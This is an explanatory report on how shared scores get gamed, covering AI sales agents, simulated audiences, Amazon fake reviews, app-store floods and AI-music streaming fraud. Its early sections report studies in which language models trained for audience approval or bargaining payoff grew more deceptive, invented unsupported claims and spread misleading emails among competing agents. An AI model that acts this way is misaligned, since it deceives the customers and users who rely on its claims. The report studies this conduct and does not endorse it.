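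Honesty may reduce sales less in practice. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested a sales agent on 100 commercial websites. The agent's training favored replies that led toward a purchase but also included 34,000 examples of limits, such as making no claims absent from the catalog. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of its messages, compared with 0.56% for GPT-5.2 in the same chat window. Visitors who chatted with the sales agent were 21.6% more likely to buy, book or become a sales lead. A version trained without the limits scored only slightly higher with simulated customers, 7.13 out of 10 compared with 7.01.

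Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the agent and reports no independent review of the statistics. The trial also did not compare how honest the agent was with websites' customers before and after its sales training, so it does not show whether the training made the agent more or less honest.

### How far a simulated audience can be trusted

El and Zou's main results depend on the choices of one model playing 20 characters. When they replaced the characters' biographies with short demographic profiles, the trained models still won more often than untrained ones, but misbehavior rose in only 13 of the 20 combinations. Deceptive marketing and populist language increased with both the biographical and demographic audiences. With the demographic audience, disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly.

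El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. In 925 choices by 38 participants, the trained model's pitch won 56.2% of the time, compared with 55.9% in simulation. This is good evidence that the training also makes sales pitches more appealing to human buyers, but the test did not include speeches or posts. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to reject invented facts.

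Other research on simulated audiences gives mixed results. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that adding news to simulated users' feeds changed their engagement in the same direction as in a field experiment with people. However, Tannenbaum cites a sales benchmark on which scores from two customer simulators had a correlation of only 0.24, so which models sold best depended heavily on the simulator.

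### When every competitor trains

The name *Moloch's Bargain* alludes to an essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off. During training, though, each model competed only with another of its own drafts, and no rival adapted to it. The experiment measures how training for approval changes a model, but doesn't test what happens to the score when all competitors train.

One comparison comes close to answering the second question. Llama's two trained versions each beat the untrained model in about 56% of sales choices, but their advantage nearly vanished when they competed against each other, as it had with the ten websites. They split the audience 50.5% to 49.5%. Both trained versions also made deceptive pitches slightly more often, on average, than the untrained model.

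This does not show that audience approval became a worse guide to quality. To test that, researchers would need an independent rating of each text's quality and would have to check whether the audience still favored the better texts as more competitors trained. Likes could remain informative if training improved most posts and added false numbers to a few, but they would become less informative if the models most prone to inventing things gained the most.

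Later simulations let models interact directly. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), researchers trained a model to maximize its own payoff in bargaining, and it became a stronger but less honest negotiator. When they trained both sides together, they settled into a one-sided equilibrium that reduced their combined welfare. This is evidence about how models adapt to each other, but the two sides were bargaining with each other rather than competing for the same audience.

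*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 emails that models sent one another in a simulated market. The models had not been trained to win. A classifier marked 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims. A model was more likely to send a misaligned email when its inventory was low or after receiving one, which suggests that dishonesty can spread between competitors. The rate fell over time and was unrelated to model capability. Every run used the same competitive setting, so the study cannot show how much of the dishonesty was due to competition.

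### Generated posts in social feeds

Experiments suggest AI-generated posts can attract more engagement than human ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written by a language model averaged an engagement score of 0.64, compared with 0.54 for human-written appeals, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Personalizing the model's appeals brought no further gain.

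In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on the most-liked comments under climate videos. Its comments had a predicted engagement score of 7.25, compared with 2.20 for a model trained on randomly chosen comments and 2.37 for one trained on extreme climate denial. These scores are estimates based on similarity to other comments, not counts of likes.

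Neither experiment measured engagement in a live feed or varied the adoption rate.

### Upvotes on a network of agents

Upvotes are the shared score on Moltbook, an agent-only network, but they barely reflect what a post contains. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of all upvotes, while more than half of posts got none. Downvotes amounted to only 0.6% of the number of upvotes, whereas on Reddit they typically make up 10 to 20% of votes.

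Moltbook also gives each agent a reputation score called karma. The correlation between an agent's karma and its activity was only 0.05. The agent with the most karma had 235,000 points but had published four posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that accounts like this one did not earn their karma by participating.

Upvotes correlated somewhat with the number of comments (0.32). The researchers think the likely reason is that early upvotes lift a post in the feed, where more agents see it and respond. But one post had only two upvotes and, by the site's own count, 99,463 comments.

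Moltbook is a poor test of collective gaming because its agents had little reason to want upvotes. The platform did not reward upvotes, and agents at first ignored its general advice to upvote good posts. Its membership count also overstates activity. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the site's homepage advertised more than 2.8 million agents, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found only about 121,000 that had posted.

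Posts from such a network could also affect later models trained on them. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that fine-tuning language models on Moltbook text made them less truthful, but fine-tuning on the same amount of Reddit text reduced truthfulness to a similar extent.

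## Marketplace reviews and star ratings

Unlike upvotes on Moltbook, which bring an agent almost nothing, star ratings on Amazon affect how much a seller earns. Shoppers cannot try a product before ordering it, so they rely on reviews from earlier buyers, which the site summarizes as an average rating between one and five stars. Restaurants, hotels and apps have similar scores. A high rating persuades more shoppers to buy a product, and the extra sales and reviews can raise it in the site's search results, where more shoppers will see it. A seller can get a high rating by offering a good product or by paying for favorable reviews.

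### The price of a five-star review

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studies private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. According to a 2020 draft, about 23 groups were active on a typical day in 2019. On average, each had 16,000 members and received 568 requests for reviews a day.

A seller posts a photo of the product, without a link that Amazon could trace. An interested member messages the seller, finds the product on Amazon, pays the full price and posts a five-star review. The seller then refunds the price and usually the sales tax and PayPal fee. About 15% of the offers added a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the reviewer bought the product, the review carries Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge.

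Such a review can pay for itself quickly, especially if the product costs little to make relative to its price. *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews* (Gandhi and Hollenbeck, 2023) compares two products that both sell for $25, one of which costs $15 to make and the other $20. For the first, the seller sends the reviewer about $27.37, including tax and fees, and gets back $23 from the sale after Amazon's 8% commission. With the $15 cost of the product, the review costs the seller about $19.37 in total. Each genuine sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. The product that costs $20 to make earns only $3 per sale, so its review takes 8.1 extra sales to pay for itself.

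He and colleagues followed about 1,500 products whose sellers had posted in the groups. Many already had high ratings and plenty of reviews. After a seller began recruiting, new reviews per week roughly doubled and the average rating rose by 0.08 stars, but the rating fell back within two to four weeks. The researchers used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect of manipulation on sales and found that it was large.

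The best evidence of product quality comes from the reviews that arrived after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. Ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for young products, which suggests that most sellers who bought reviews were selling poor products. In theory, fake reviews could have been harmless. If sellers of good products had gained the most from an early boost, they would have bought the most reviews, and a high rating would still have indicated a good product, much as tailored cover letters once indicated able freelancers.

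### What a top rating tells a shopper

Suppose 50 of 100 sellers are good and 50 are bad. Honest reviews give a top rating to 40 of the good sellers and 10 of the bad ones, so a shopper who picks a top-rated seller has an 80% chance of getting a good one. If half of the remaining sellers then buy a top rating, adding 5 good sellers and 20 bad ones, the top-rated sellers now include 45 good and 30 bad, and the chance falls to 60%.

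The size and even the direction of the change depend on who buys.

| Who buys a top rating | Sellers with a top rating | Good sellers among them | Good sellers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 80% | 20% |
| Half of the rest, good and bad alike | 75 | 60% | 20% |
| 25 bad sellers | 75 | 53% | 40% |
| 10 good sellers | 60 | 83% | 0% |
| All the rest | 100 | 50% | – |

When good and bad sellers buy ratings at the same rate, a lower rating means what it did before, but only half as many sellers have one. When only bad sellers buy, the top rating loses more of its meaning, and a lower rating becomes a weaker warning because a larger share of the sellers who still have one are good. When only good sellers buy, ratings become more informative.

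### Misinformation and mistrust

Shoppers in this example can lose in two ways. Those who have never heard of fake reviews still think a top rating means an 80% chance of quality, so some of them choose bad sellers. Those who know about fake reviews assume 60%, which is right on average, but they also discount the 40 good sellers who earned their rating. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) calls the first effect misinformation and the second mistrust, and estimates how much each matters on Amazon. The paper's December 2024 draft gives the method and most of the figures.

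In a survey to measure mistrust, 401 people each looked at ten Amazon product pages and estimated how likely it was that the seller had bought reviews. The average answer was 42% for products whose sellers had bought reviews and 39% for the others. In a second survey, 100 other people could also read some of the reviews, and those who did gave average answers of 35.2% and 34.8%, respectively.

People were more suspicious of higher ratings, particularly when few reviews supported them. They also underestimated how heavily manipulators rely on fake reviews, guessing on average that 38% of a product's reviews were fake, while the researchers estimated 47%.

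The payments for accurate answers gave people a reason to misreport their beliefs. Someone who answered 40% earned 40 cents if the seller had bought reviews and 60 cents otherwise. A person who believed the chance was 40% would expect to earn 52 cents by saying so, but 60 cents by answering 0%. Most people probably did not take advantage of this, since the median answers were 40% and 36%.

The researchers then built a model of demand in which shoppers infer quality from a rating:

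expected quality = *P* × quality if the seller bought reviews + (1 − *P*) × quality if the seller is honest.

Here *P* is the shopper's estimate, taken from the survey, of the chance that the seller bought reviews. Quality means the chance that a genuine reviewer gives five stars. The researchers estimated quality at 41% for the average product with purchased reviews and 64% for the average honest one, which supports the earlier finding that mostly poor products buy reviews. They used weekly sales data to measure how demand responds to price and expected quality.

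Finally, the researchers simulated the same market without fake reviews. Removing them would lower the ratings of manipulated products by 0.7 stars on average. The comparison suggests that fake reviews raise the unit sales of manipulated products by 27.2% and reduce those of products whose sellers don't buy them by 4.4%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, which reports figures from the 2025 version. The draft's estimates were 25.4% and 4.1%.

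In the draft's sample, manipulators gained $3.7 million in profit, honest sellers lost $4.3 million, and shoppers were $1.1 million worse off. Most of the manipulators' gain therefore came from other people's losses, as it did when one of the ten websites gamed the ranking. The loss to a single shopper was small, given as $0.24 in the draft's introduction and $0.15 in its results, for products with a median price of about $24.

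The simulation also separates the two channels. The table shows how shoppers' welfare (the value of their purchases minus what they pay) differs from its level in a market with no fake reviews and full trust.

| Situation | If prices stay the same | After sellers adjust prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, trusting shoppers | −0.73% | −0.79% |
| No fake reviews, suspicious shoppers | −0.04% | +0.15% |
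| Fake reviews, suspicious shoppers | −0.78% | −0.68% |

Misinformation causes nearly all the harm. Mistrust alone slightly helps shoppers, because sellers who cannot stand out through their ratings have to compete on price. The 2025 version claims only that price competition largely offsets the harm from mistrust.

An experiment found a much greater loss. For *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022) asked 10,000 people in the UK to choose among five equally priced products on a site that resembled Amazon. Fake reviews led more of them to choose worse products, at an estimated cost of 12 cents per dollar spent. The experiment measured people's choices directly, whereas the Amazon losses come from a model. But it captured only the effect of misinformation, not the price changes that reduce the loss in a real market.

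The Amazon model treats the set of sellers who buy reviews as fixed, so it cannot show what would happen if more of them did. It does suggest that many don't because they would gain too little. Most manipulators would recover the cost of their first fake review within a few quarters, but honest sellers would recover it within two years on only about half of their products. Those products tend to have more and better reviews already, so one more adds little. All ten websites gained by gaming, whatever the others did, but on Amazon the benefit varies enough between sellers that adoption stops well short of 100%.

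### When a perfect score becomes suspicious

In the example of the 100 sellers, a top rating remains a better sign than a lower one, however many sellers buy it, as long as good and bad sellers buy at the same rate. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) shows mathematically how a lower rating can become the better sign when there are at least three possible ratings.

In Nguyen's model, every seller has an honest rating and can pay to raise it. Buyers know this and judge each score by the share of good sellers among those who display it. A higher score can benefit a seller because buyers may trust the seller more, and because the platform may reward the score itself, such as with a badge or better placement. Airbnb, for example, requires an overall rating of at least 4.8, among other things, for Superhost status.

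In this model, a 5.0 can be less trusted than a 4.9 only if it brings a larger bonus. If a 5.0 earned no more trust and no larger bonus, nobody would pay extra to go from 4.9 to 5.0. Only sellers who had honestly earned a 5.0 would then display one, which would make it the more credible score. Cheap fake reviews are therefore not enough to make a perfect score suspicious.

If only a 5.0 earns a bonus, and the bonus is large enough, sellers who would otherwise have paid for a 4.9 pay for a 5.0 instead. The few who still display a 4.9 have earned it. So many sellers of every kind get a 5.0 that the share of good sellers among them approaches the market average. If an honest 4.9 indicates above-average quality, a 4.9 is then more credible than a 5.0.

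Nguyen illustrates this with an invented market in which half of the sellers are good and ratings run from 4.4 to 5.0. A bonus of 1 is worth as much as moving buyers from being sure that a seller is bad to being sure that it is good. The last column shows how much the ratings help buyers decide whether to buy, scaled so that it is 100 when there is no bonus.

| Bonus for a 5.0 | Sellers displaying 5.0 | Good sellers at 5.0 | Good sellers at 4.9 | Usefulness of ratings |
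|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 79.0% | 68.0% | 100 |
| 2 | 50.2% | 65.3% | 80.1% | 85 |
| 16 | 93.2% | 52.5% | 81.1% | 17 |
| 100 | 99.998% | 50.0% | 81.1% | 0.005 |

The reversal first appears at a bonus of about 0.65. At a bonus of 100, a 4.9 rating is still very strong evidence that a seller is good, but only 2 sellers in 100,000 are rated below 5.0. Even buyers who know all this cannot tell which of the 5.0 sellers earned their score. This extends Frankel and Kartik's point that higher stakes can make a score less informative. It shows that a particular rating can become more trustworthy while the rating system as a whole becomes nearly useless.

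The model assumes that good and bad sellers with the same honest rating find it equally easy to game their ratings. If good sellers found it easier, a purchased rating would itself be a sign of quality. The model also assumes that buyers see only the average score, whereas shoppers on Amazon also see the number of reviews. Nguyen did not test the prediction on data from a real platform. Some research has found that people are most likely to buy at a rating slightly below perfect, but Nguyen points out that price, placement and the number of reviews could also explain that.

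### Language models and one-star reviews

Most of the cost of a fake Amazon review comes from buying the product, so software that writes the text saves a seller little money. Language models are likely to matter more on sites that accept reviews without proof of purchase. On Trustpilot, where people review companies, 40% of the reviews from 2023 and 2024 were unverified.

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, compared 2.8 million Trustpilot reviews from the weeks before and after ten dates, within a two-year period, when OpenAI released new models or cut its prices. Verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, served as the control group. News or seasonal events should affect both verified and unverified reviews, but companies would find it easier to post unverified fakes.

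Relative to verified reviews, the share of unverified reviews with one star rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share with five stars fell by 0.46 points. The average rating fell by 0.017 stars. The shift was greatest three to five days after the event, and it came from new models rather than price cuts. Price cuts plausibly mattered less because OpenAI's models could already write a review of average length, 33 words, for well under a cent.

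Lerman and colleagues infer that some companies were using AI to attack their rivals. On Amazon, such attacks are rarely profitable because the attacker has to buy the rival's product at full price, the rival keeps the money, and the shoppers it loses may go to a third seller. On Trustpilot, an unverified one-star review costs no more to post than a five-star one. A company may also be less likely to get caught attacking a rival than praising itself.

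The study did not identify any individual AI-written review or attacker, so this explanation remains uncertain. Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake. If its filters catch self-promotion more often than attacks, the remaining reviews could become more negative even if most companies use AI to praise themselves. Unhappy customers using a new model to write complaints might also produce this pattern. Neither the number of reviews nor the similarity of their wording changed significantly. However, the method detects only the immediate response to ten events, so it could miss a large amount of ongoing AI use.

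Readers are unlikely to spot such attacks. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* that people distinguished real product reviews from AI-written fakes with 50.8% accuracy, which is close to chance. Language models did no better. People tended to doubt positive reviews and were especially poor at judging fake negative ones.

### AI-written reviews and fake reviews

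Direct estimates of how many reviews are AI-written depend on detectors. In *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025), the company Pangram ran its detector on 30,000 reviews from the front pages of 500 best-selling products and classified 909 as AI-written. Pangram sells this detector, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The sample also covers only best-selling products, and sellers of less popular products may have more reason to buy reviews.

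Seventy-four percent of the AI-written reviews gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human-written ones. This is the opposite of the shift on Trustpilot, but it fits the fact that sellers on Amazon can promote themselves more cheaply than they can attack a rival.

A review written with AI isn't necessarily fake, since a customer may use a chatbot to put a real opinion into words. People also write fake reviews without AI, as the paid reviewers in the Facebook groups were doing three years before ChatGPT. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 British government study which estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on e-commerce platforms was fake, whether written by people or software.

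AI can also make existing fake reviews more influential. Amazon shows shoppers an AI-generated summary that draws on keywords from a product's reviews. Zhai and Ching argue in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* that the wording of fake reviews gives them too much weight in these summaries. After Amazon introduced the summaries, sales ranks improved by about 20% for products likely to have fake reviews and worsened by about 10% for products sold by Amazon itself, which are less open to manipulation. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap.

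### Verification, removal and the law

Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need reliable proof of purchase. Requiring it makes fake reviews more expensive but does not prevent them, as the Facebook groups show. In Pangram's sample, 93% of the AI-written reviews had the "Verified Purchase" badge.

Another approach is to look at who writes the reviews. Sellers who recruit reviewers from the same groups end up sharing many of them, so their products stand out in a network that links products by shared reviewers. Better AI writing alone would not hide these links. A classifier used by Gandhi and colleagues, which combines the links with other data, is 86% accurate at identifying products with purchased reviews.

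Amazon says that it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024 and took legal action against 115 fake-review brokers in two years. These figures measure effort but do not show how many fake reviews got through. The 2020 draft by He and colleagues reported that Amazon eventually deleted about a third of the reviews of the products they followed, and the published version raised that figure to about half. But deletion took more than 100 days on average, long after the short boost to a product's rating had ended.

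Amazon earns a commission on every sale, including sales that fake reviews bring in. In the 2024 simulation, if all fake reviews were deleted but shoppers remained suspicious, Amazon's commission income would fall by 0.8%, because ratings would fall and trust would not rise. If shoppers also came to trust the ratings fully, its income would rise by 1%. According to the draft's text, fake reviews slightly increase Amazon's revenue, which contradicts these figures from its table. The 2025 version's conclusion is that fake reviews harm the platform.

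In October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission introduced a rule that bans buying and selling fake consumer reviews, with a maximum penalty of almost $52,000 per violation. It had brought a case in February 2019 against a company that bought Amazon reviews for a weight-loss supplement.

A penalty of this size could deter sellers even if the FTC seldom imposed it. If a fake review brought in ten extra sales of the $25 product, which costs $15 to make, the seller would gain about $61. A 1 in 850 chance of the maximum penalty would cancel that gain. The threat is weaker for sellers whom the FTC cannot easily reach. He and colleagues matched sellers in the Facebook groups to trademark records and found that more than 80% were from China.

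The evidence on fake reviews does not yet show whether the rule has reduced them. He et al. collected their Facebook data in 2019 and 2020, before the rule was introduced. Only two of the ten dates in the Trustpilot study fall after its introduction, and there is no earlier sample to compare with Pangram's from 2025.

Honest sellers would not recover immediately even if the rule worked perfectly. In the 2024 simulation, removing every fake review restored about two thirds of honest sellers' lost profit, and they regained the rest only once shoppers trusted ratings again. The recovery could be even slower, because according to UCLA Anderson Review's account of the 2025 version, mistrust hurts honest sellers more than the fake reviews do.

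## App stores and music services flooded with generated entries

In app stores and on music streaming services, AI can generate the products as well as fake reviews of them, so one person can enter hundreds or even thousands of items in the same competition. People have little more time for apps and songs than before, so new entries can *dilute* the rewards for others by spreading the same attention or money over more items. Honest products can also do this by being numerous or popular. Manipulation, such as faking downloads, ratings or plays, also distorts the scores that determine which products get attention.

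### What an app's rank depends on

Apple and Google do not publish the exact formulas they use to rank apps in their stores. Apple tells developers that search rankings depend on how well an app's title, keywords and category match the query, and on user behavior such as downloads and ratings. Top charts depend mainly on downloads. A high place on a chart brings more downloads, which help keep the app there, so a developer may profit from paying for the first few thousand downloads.

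Keywords are the easiest of these signals to change. Downloads rose by a median of 2.9% in the month after apps added terms such as "AI" or "LLM" to their titles or descriptions, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Apps referencing AI in names or descriptions reach 7.5 billion downloads*. Adding the terms without the features would be gaming, but many of these apps had also gained new AI features, so the terms may have been accurate and the extra downloads deserved.

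### More new apps, no more use

The number of new apps rose steeply in early 2026 after years of little growth. Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* cites data from Appfigures, a company that tracks app stores, showing that first-quarter releases were 60% higher than a year earlier on Apple's and Google's stores combined, and 80% higher on Apple's alone. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect* puts the rise on Apple's store at 84%. An 80% rise means 180 new apps for every 100 a year earlier, so claims that releases rose by 180% may confuse the new level with the increase.

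MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* advises caution about such companies' reports but finds this one believable. The growth began in late 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which many people used to write software. Apple also says AI development tools are driving a surge in submissions.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined four major app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. They argue that writing code is only one step in producing software, and that the human work that remains is a bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither easily replaces the other. If the price of AI effort relative to human effort halved, developers would use only about 19% more AI effort per unit of human effort.

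Flat usage does not show that the new apps took users away from the old ones. Suppose 100 new apps used to share 1,000 hours of use a day, and 180 now share the same total. The average falls from 10 hours per app to 5.6. But if nobody opens the 80 additional apps, the other 100 still average 10 hours, and the only harm is that people have more apps to search through.

### Unwanted apps and manipulated charts

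A download chart is a positional metric, meaning that it ranks apps against each other, so a developer who buys downloads pushes rivals down. A few manipulated apps can therefore make the chart misleading. Apps that nobody downloads don't displace any rivals, however many there are, so a flood of new apps can leave the chart as informative as before if their developers are honest.

Apple reported its 2025 enforcement in *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). The table compares Apple's figures with those Google published for Google Play.

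| Action in 2025 | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and reviews blocked | nearly 195 million | 160 million |
| Apps refused publication | over 1.2 million | over 1.75 million |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,000 | over 80,000 |
| New customer accounts refused | 1.1 billion | – |
| Existing customer accounts deactivated | 40.4 million | – |
| Apps kept out of search results | nearly 7,800 | – |
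| Apps kept off the charts | nearly 11,500 | – |

The blocked ratings and reviews amount to about 15% of the 1.3 billion that Apple processed. Bots can also use fake customer accounts to download and rate apps. Rejected apps are a poorer measure of gaming. Apple rejected more than 2 million of 9.1 million submissions of new apps and updates, but it classed only about 371,000 of the rejected submissions as copies, spam or otherwise misleading. It rejected 443,000 for privacy violations, which are unrelated to rank.

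Like Amazon's count of blocked reviews, these figures do not show how much manipulation got through. Changes from year to year can also be hard to interpret. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports that Google had blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024. Google attributes the drop to its defenses discouraging people from trying, but weaker detection would also have lowered the number.

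Google says it prevented an average drop of half a star for apps targeted by "review bombing", in which many people post bad reviews at once. That estimate depends on Google correctly distinguishing coordinated campaigns from genuine waves of complaints.

Enforcement can also hurt honest developers. OECD's *Apple Uses AI to Block Billions in App Store Fraud* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Apple's systems wrongly flagged some legitimate developers and caused them economic harm. The entry is an AI-generated summary and gives no number, so it shows little about how common such mistakes are.

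### How fake plays drain a royalty pool

A song with no human listeners can earn money on a music service if software plays it, whereas an app that nobody uses earns little. Cooke (2026) explains in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that each service shares its revenue every month among the artists, songwriters and companies behind the music. Under the usual rule, a recording's share of the money equals its share of all plays, so most services do not pay a fixed price per play.

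Suppose a service has $1 million to distribute and its customers play songs 200 million times. Each play earns 0.50 cents. If bots add 10 million fake plays, the same money covers 210 million plays, and each earns 0.476 cents. Every artist loses 4.8%, including those whose music has nothing in common with the fake songs. An artist with 100,000 plays gets $476 instead of $500. In general,

share lost by every artist = fake plays ÷ (genuine plays + fake plays).

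| Fake plays | Pay per play | Loss for every artist | Total paid for fake plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 cents | 0% | $0 |
| 10 million | 0.476 cents | 4.8% | $47,600 |
| 20 million | 0.455 cents | 9.1% | $90,900 |
| 200 million | 0.250 cents | 50% | $500,000 |
| 800 million | 0.100 cents | 80% | $800,000 |

Competition between fraudsters does little to discourage fraud in this market. When a second fraudster adds another 10 million fake plays, the first one's income falls only from $47,600 to $45,500. If a fake play costs 0.1 cents to produce, fraud remains profitable until there are 800 million fake plays, at which point the artists have lost four fifths of their income. The losses fall mainly on honest artists, unlike in the case of the ten websites, which all gamed the ranking and all ended up worse off.

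If the service detects and refuses to pay for 80% of fake plays, the first ones earn an average of 0.1 cents each, just enough to cover their cost, so nobody would have a reason to start faking plays.

An AI-generated song takes a share of the royalty pool only if it gets plays, and the formula counts genuine and fake plays the same way. Human artists may object to both, but only the fake plays make the count a worse measure of what people listen to.

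### AI uploads and fake plays on Deezer

The most detailed public figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that began using its own detector of AI music in January 2025. About 10% of daily uploads were AI-generated then, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The share reached 18% in April 2025 and about 44%, or nearly 75,000 tracks a day, in April 2026. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports about 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day in June. The share passed 50% on peak days, according to Deezer's notes, though headlines described it as more than half of all uploads that month.

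In October, Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, again reported nearly 90,000 AI uploads a day, and a total of more than 42 million AI tracks detected between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer had counted 13.4 million of these in 2025, which leaves an average of about 118,000 a day for the first eight months of 2026. This is well above the reported daily uploads, so the total may include older tracks that Deezer checked later.

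AI-generated tracks receive 1 to 3% of plays on Deezer. In 2025 the company classed up to 85% of those plays as fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalog. Deezer excludes the fraudulent plays it detects from its royalty calculation. Paying for them would have reduced every artist's royalties by 8%.

These numbers suggest that most streaming fraud does not involve detected AI music. Even if detected AI tracks had 3% of all plays and 85% of those were fake, those fake plays would make up about 2.6% of all plays, or a third of the fraud. The rest would involve human recordings or AI tracks that the detector missed. The calculation is rough because the 1 to 3% figure is from 2026 and the others are from 2025.

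Deezer's finding that 85% of plays of AI tracks were fraudulent does not establish its conclusion that people upload these tracks mainly to commit fraud. A few tracks with many fake plays could produce that figure even if most uploaders were hobbyists whose songs nobody played. Deezer also leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations, which reduces their genuine plays and so raises the fraudulent share.

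AI music may reach more people on services that do not exclude it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of some 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of listeners in eight countries, 74% thought they had none. The two figures cover different groups of people, and a single track was enough to be counted in the first, so they do not show how much AI music anyone plays.

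Spotify has published less than Deezer about AI tracks. In September 2025 it said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months, or about 205,000 a day. Spotify's definition of spam includes duplicates and very short tracks made to collect royalties, so this figure cannot be compared directly with Deezer's count of AI songs.

### United States v. Smith

Fraudsters used to upload a few songs and have bots play them repeatedly, but an unknown song with millions of plays attracts attention. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, AI song generators let fraudsters avoid this attention by uploading a huge number of songs and playing each one only a few thousand times.

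Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran a music streaming fraud scheme between 2017 and 2024. He used hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2024) and had up to 10,000 bot accounts playing them at a time (Compton, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, 2026). In one month of 2023, the bots produced 80.9 million plays (WSOC TV, *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme*, 2026). Spread evenly over 200,000 songs, that would be about 400 plays per song.

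Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024, alleging that the scheme had collected more than $10 million. On March 19, 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, and agreed to give up about $8 million. The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) announced the 18-month sentence on October 6. Prosecutors had asked for about four years. Cooke describes the case as the first conviction for streaming fraud in the United States, though Denmark had convicted someone earlier.

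Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had hardly affected any artists, which prosecutors and industry groups disputed. Both sides could find support for their view because the money comes from artists, but the royalty pool spreads the loss so widely that few of them would notice it.

An industry group, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, told the court that people commit this fraud partly because they see little legal risk. Repayment alone would be a weak deterrent, because a fraudster who returns the money only when caught still profits on average if the scheme is cheap to run. The prison term goes beyond repayment, but one conviction after seven years of fraud does not suggest that the risk is high.

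### Remedies and their costs

If the service identifies fake plays correctly, removing them from the royalty calculation restores the original 0.50 cents per play and costs honest artists nothing. Services cannot catch every fake, so they have added other measures.

Since 2024, Spotify has paid royalties on a recording only if it had at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. This limits how thinly a fraudster can spread fake plays. Someone with ten million fake plays a year can earn royalties on at most 10,000 songs, and concentrating the plays on fewer songs makes those songs easier to notice. But if Smith's bots had kept up their 2023 rate for a year and divided their plays evenly among 200,000 songs, each song would have had nearly 5,000 plays, enough to qualify.

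The threshold costs new and little-known musicians the most. At 0.50 cents per play, a song with 900 plays would have earned $4.50 and now earns nothing, while the money goes to more popular recordings. The threshold also gives honest musicians a new reason to cheat. Buying 100 more plays for that song would bring in $5, or 5 cents per fake play instead of half a cent. A payment that begins at a cutoff makes gaming most attractive just below it, as the bonus for a perfect rating does in Nguyen's model.

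Spotify also charges labels and distributors (the companies that deliver recordings to streaming services) for tracks with blatantly artificial plays. A fee of $10 per track would cancel the income from 2,000 fake plays in the example, and it gives distributors a reason to check their customers. But the distributor may pass the fee on to a musician who did not order the plays. A rival could also buy fake plays to hurt the musician. At 0.1 cents each, 2,000 plays would cost the rival $2 and the musician $10.

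Labels let listeners decide whether to play AI-generated music. Deezer has labeled albums with AI-generated music since June 2025, and it plans to let users hide such music from search results before the end of 2026. In its 2025 survey, 97% of people could not pick out the AI music in a test with two AI songs and one human song, so labels give most listeners information they could not get by listening. In the 2026 survey, 80% wanted labels on both AI-generated and AI-assisted music, but only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated songs. Labels do nothing against bots, which play songs regardless of who made them.

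The same is true of excluding AI tracks from recommendations, since bots play whatever their operator chooses. Exclusion mainly prevents AI songs from gaining genuine listeners. This protects human artists' share of the pool, but it also penalizes people who use AI to make songs that others would enjoy. Since July 2026, Deezer has followed a newer, narrower rule, removing AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody has played for six months. Unplayed tracks earn no royalties, so deleting them reduces clutter but does not raise anyone's pay.

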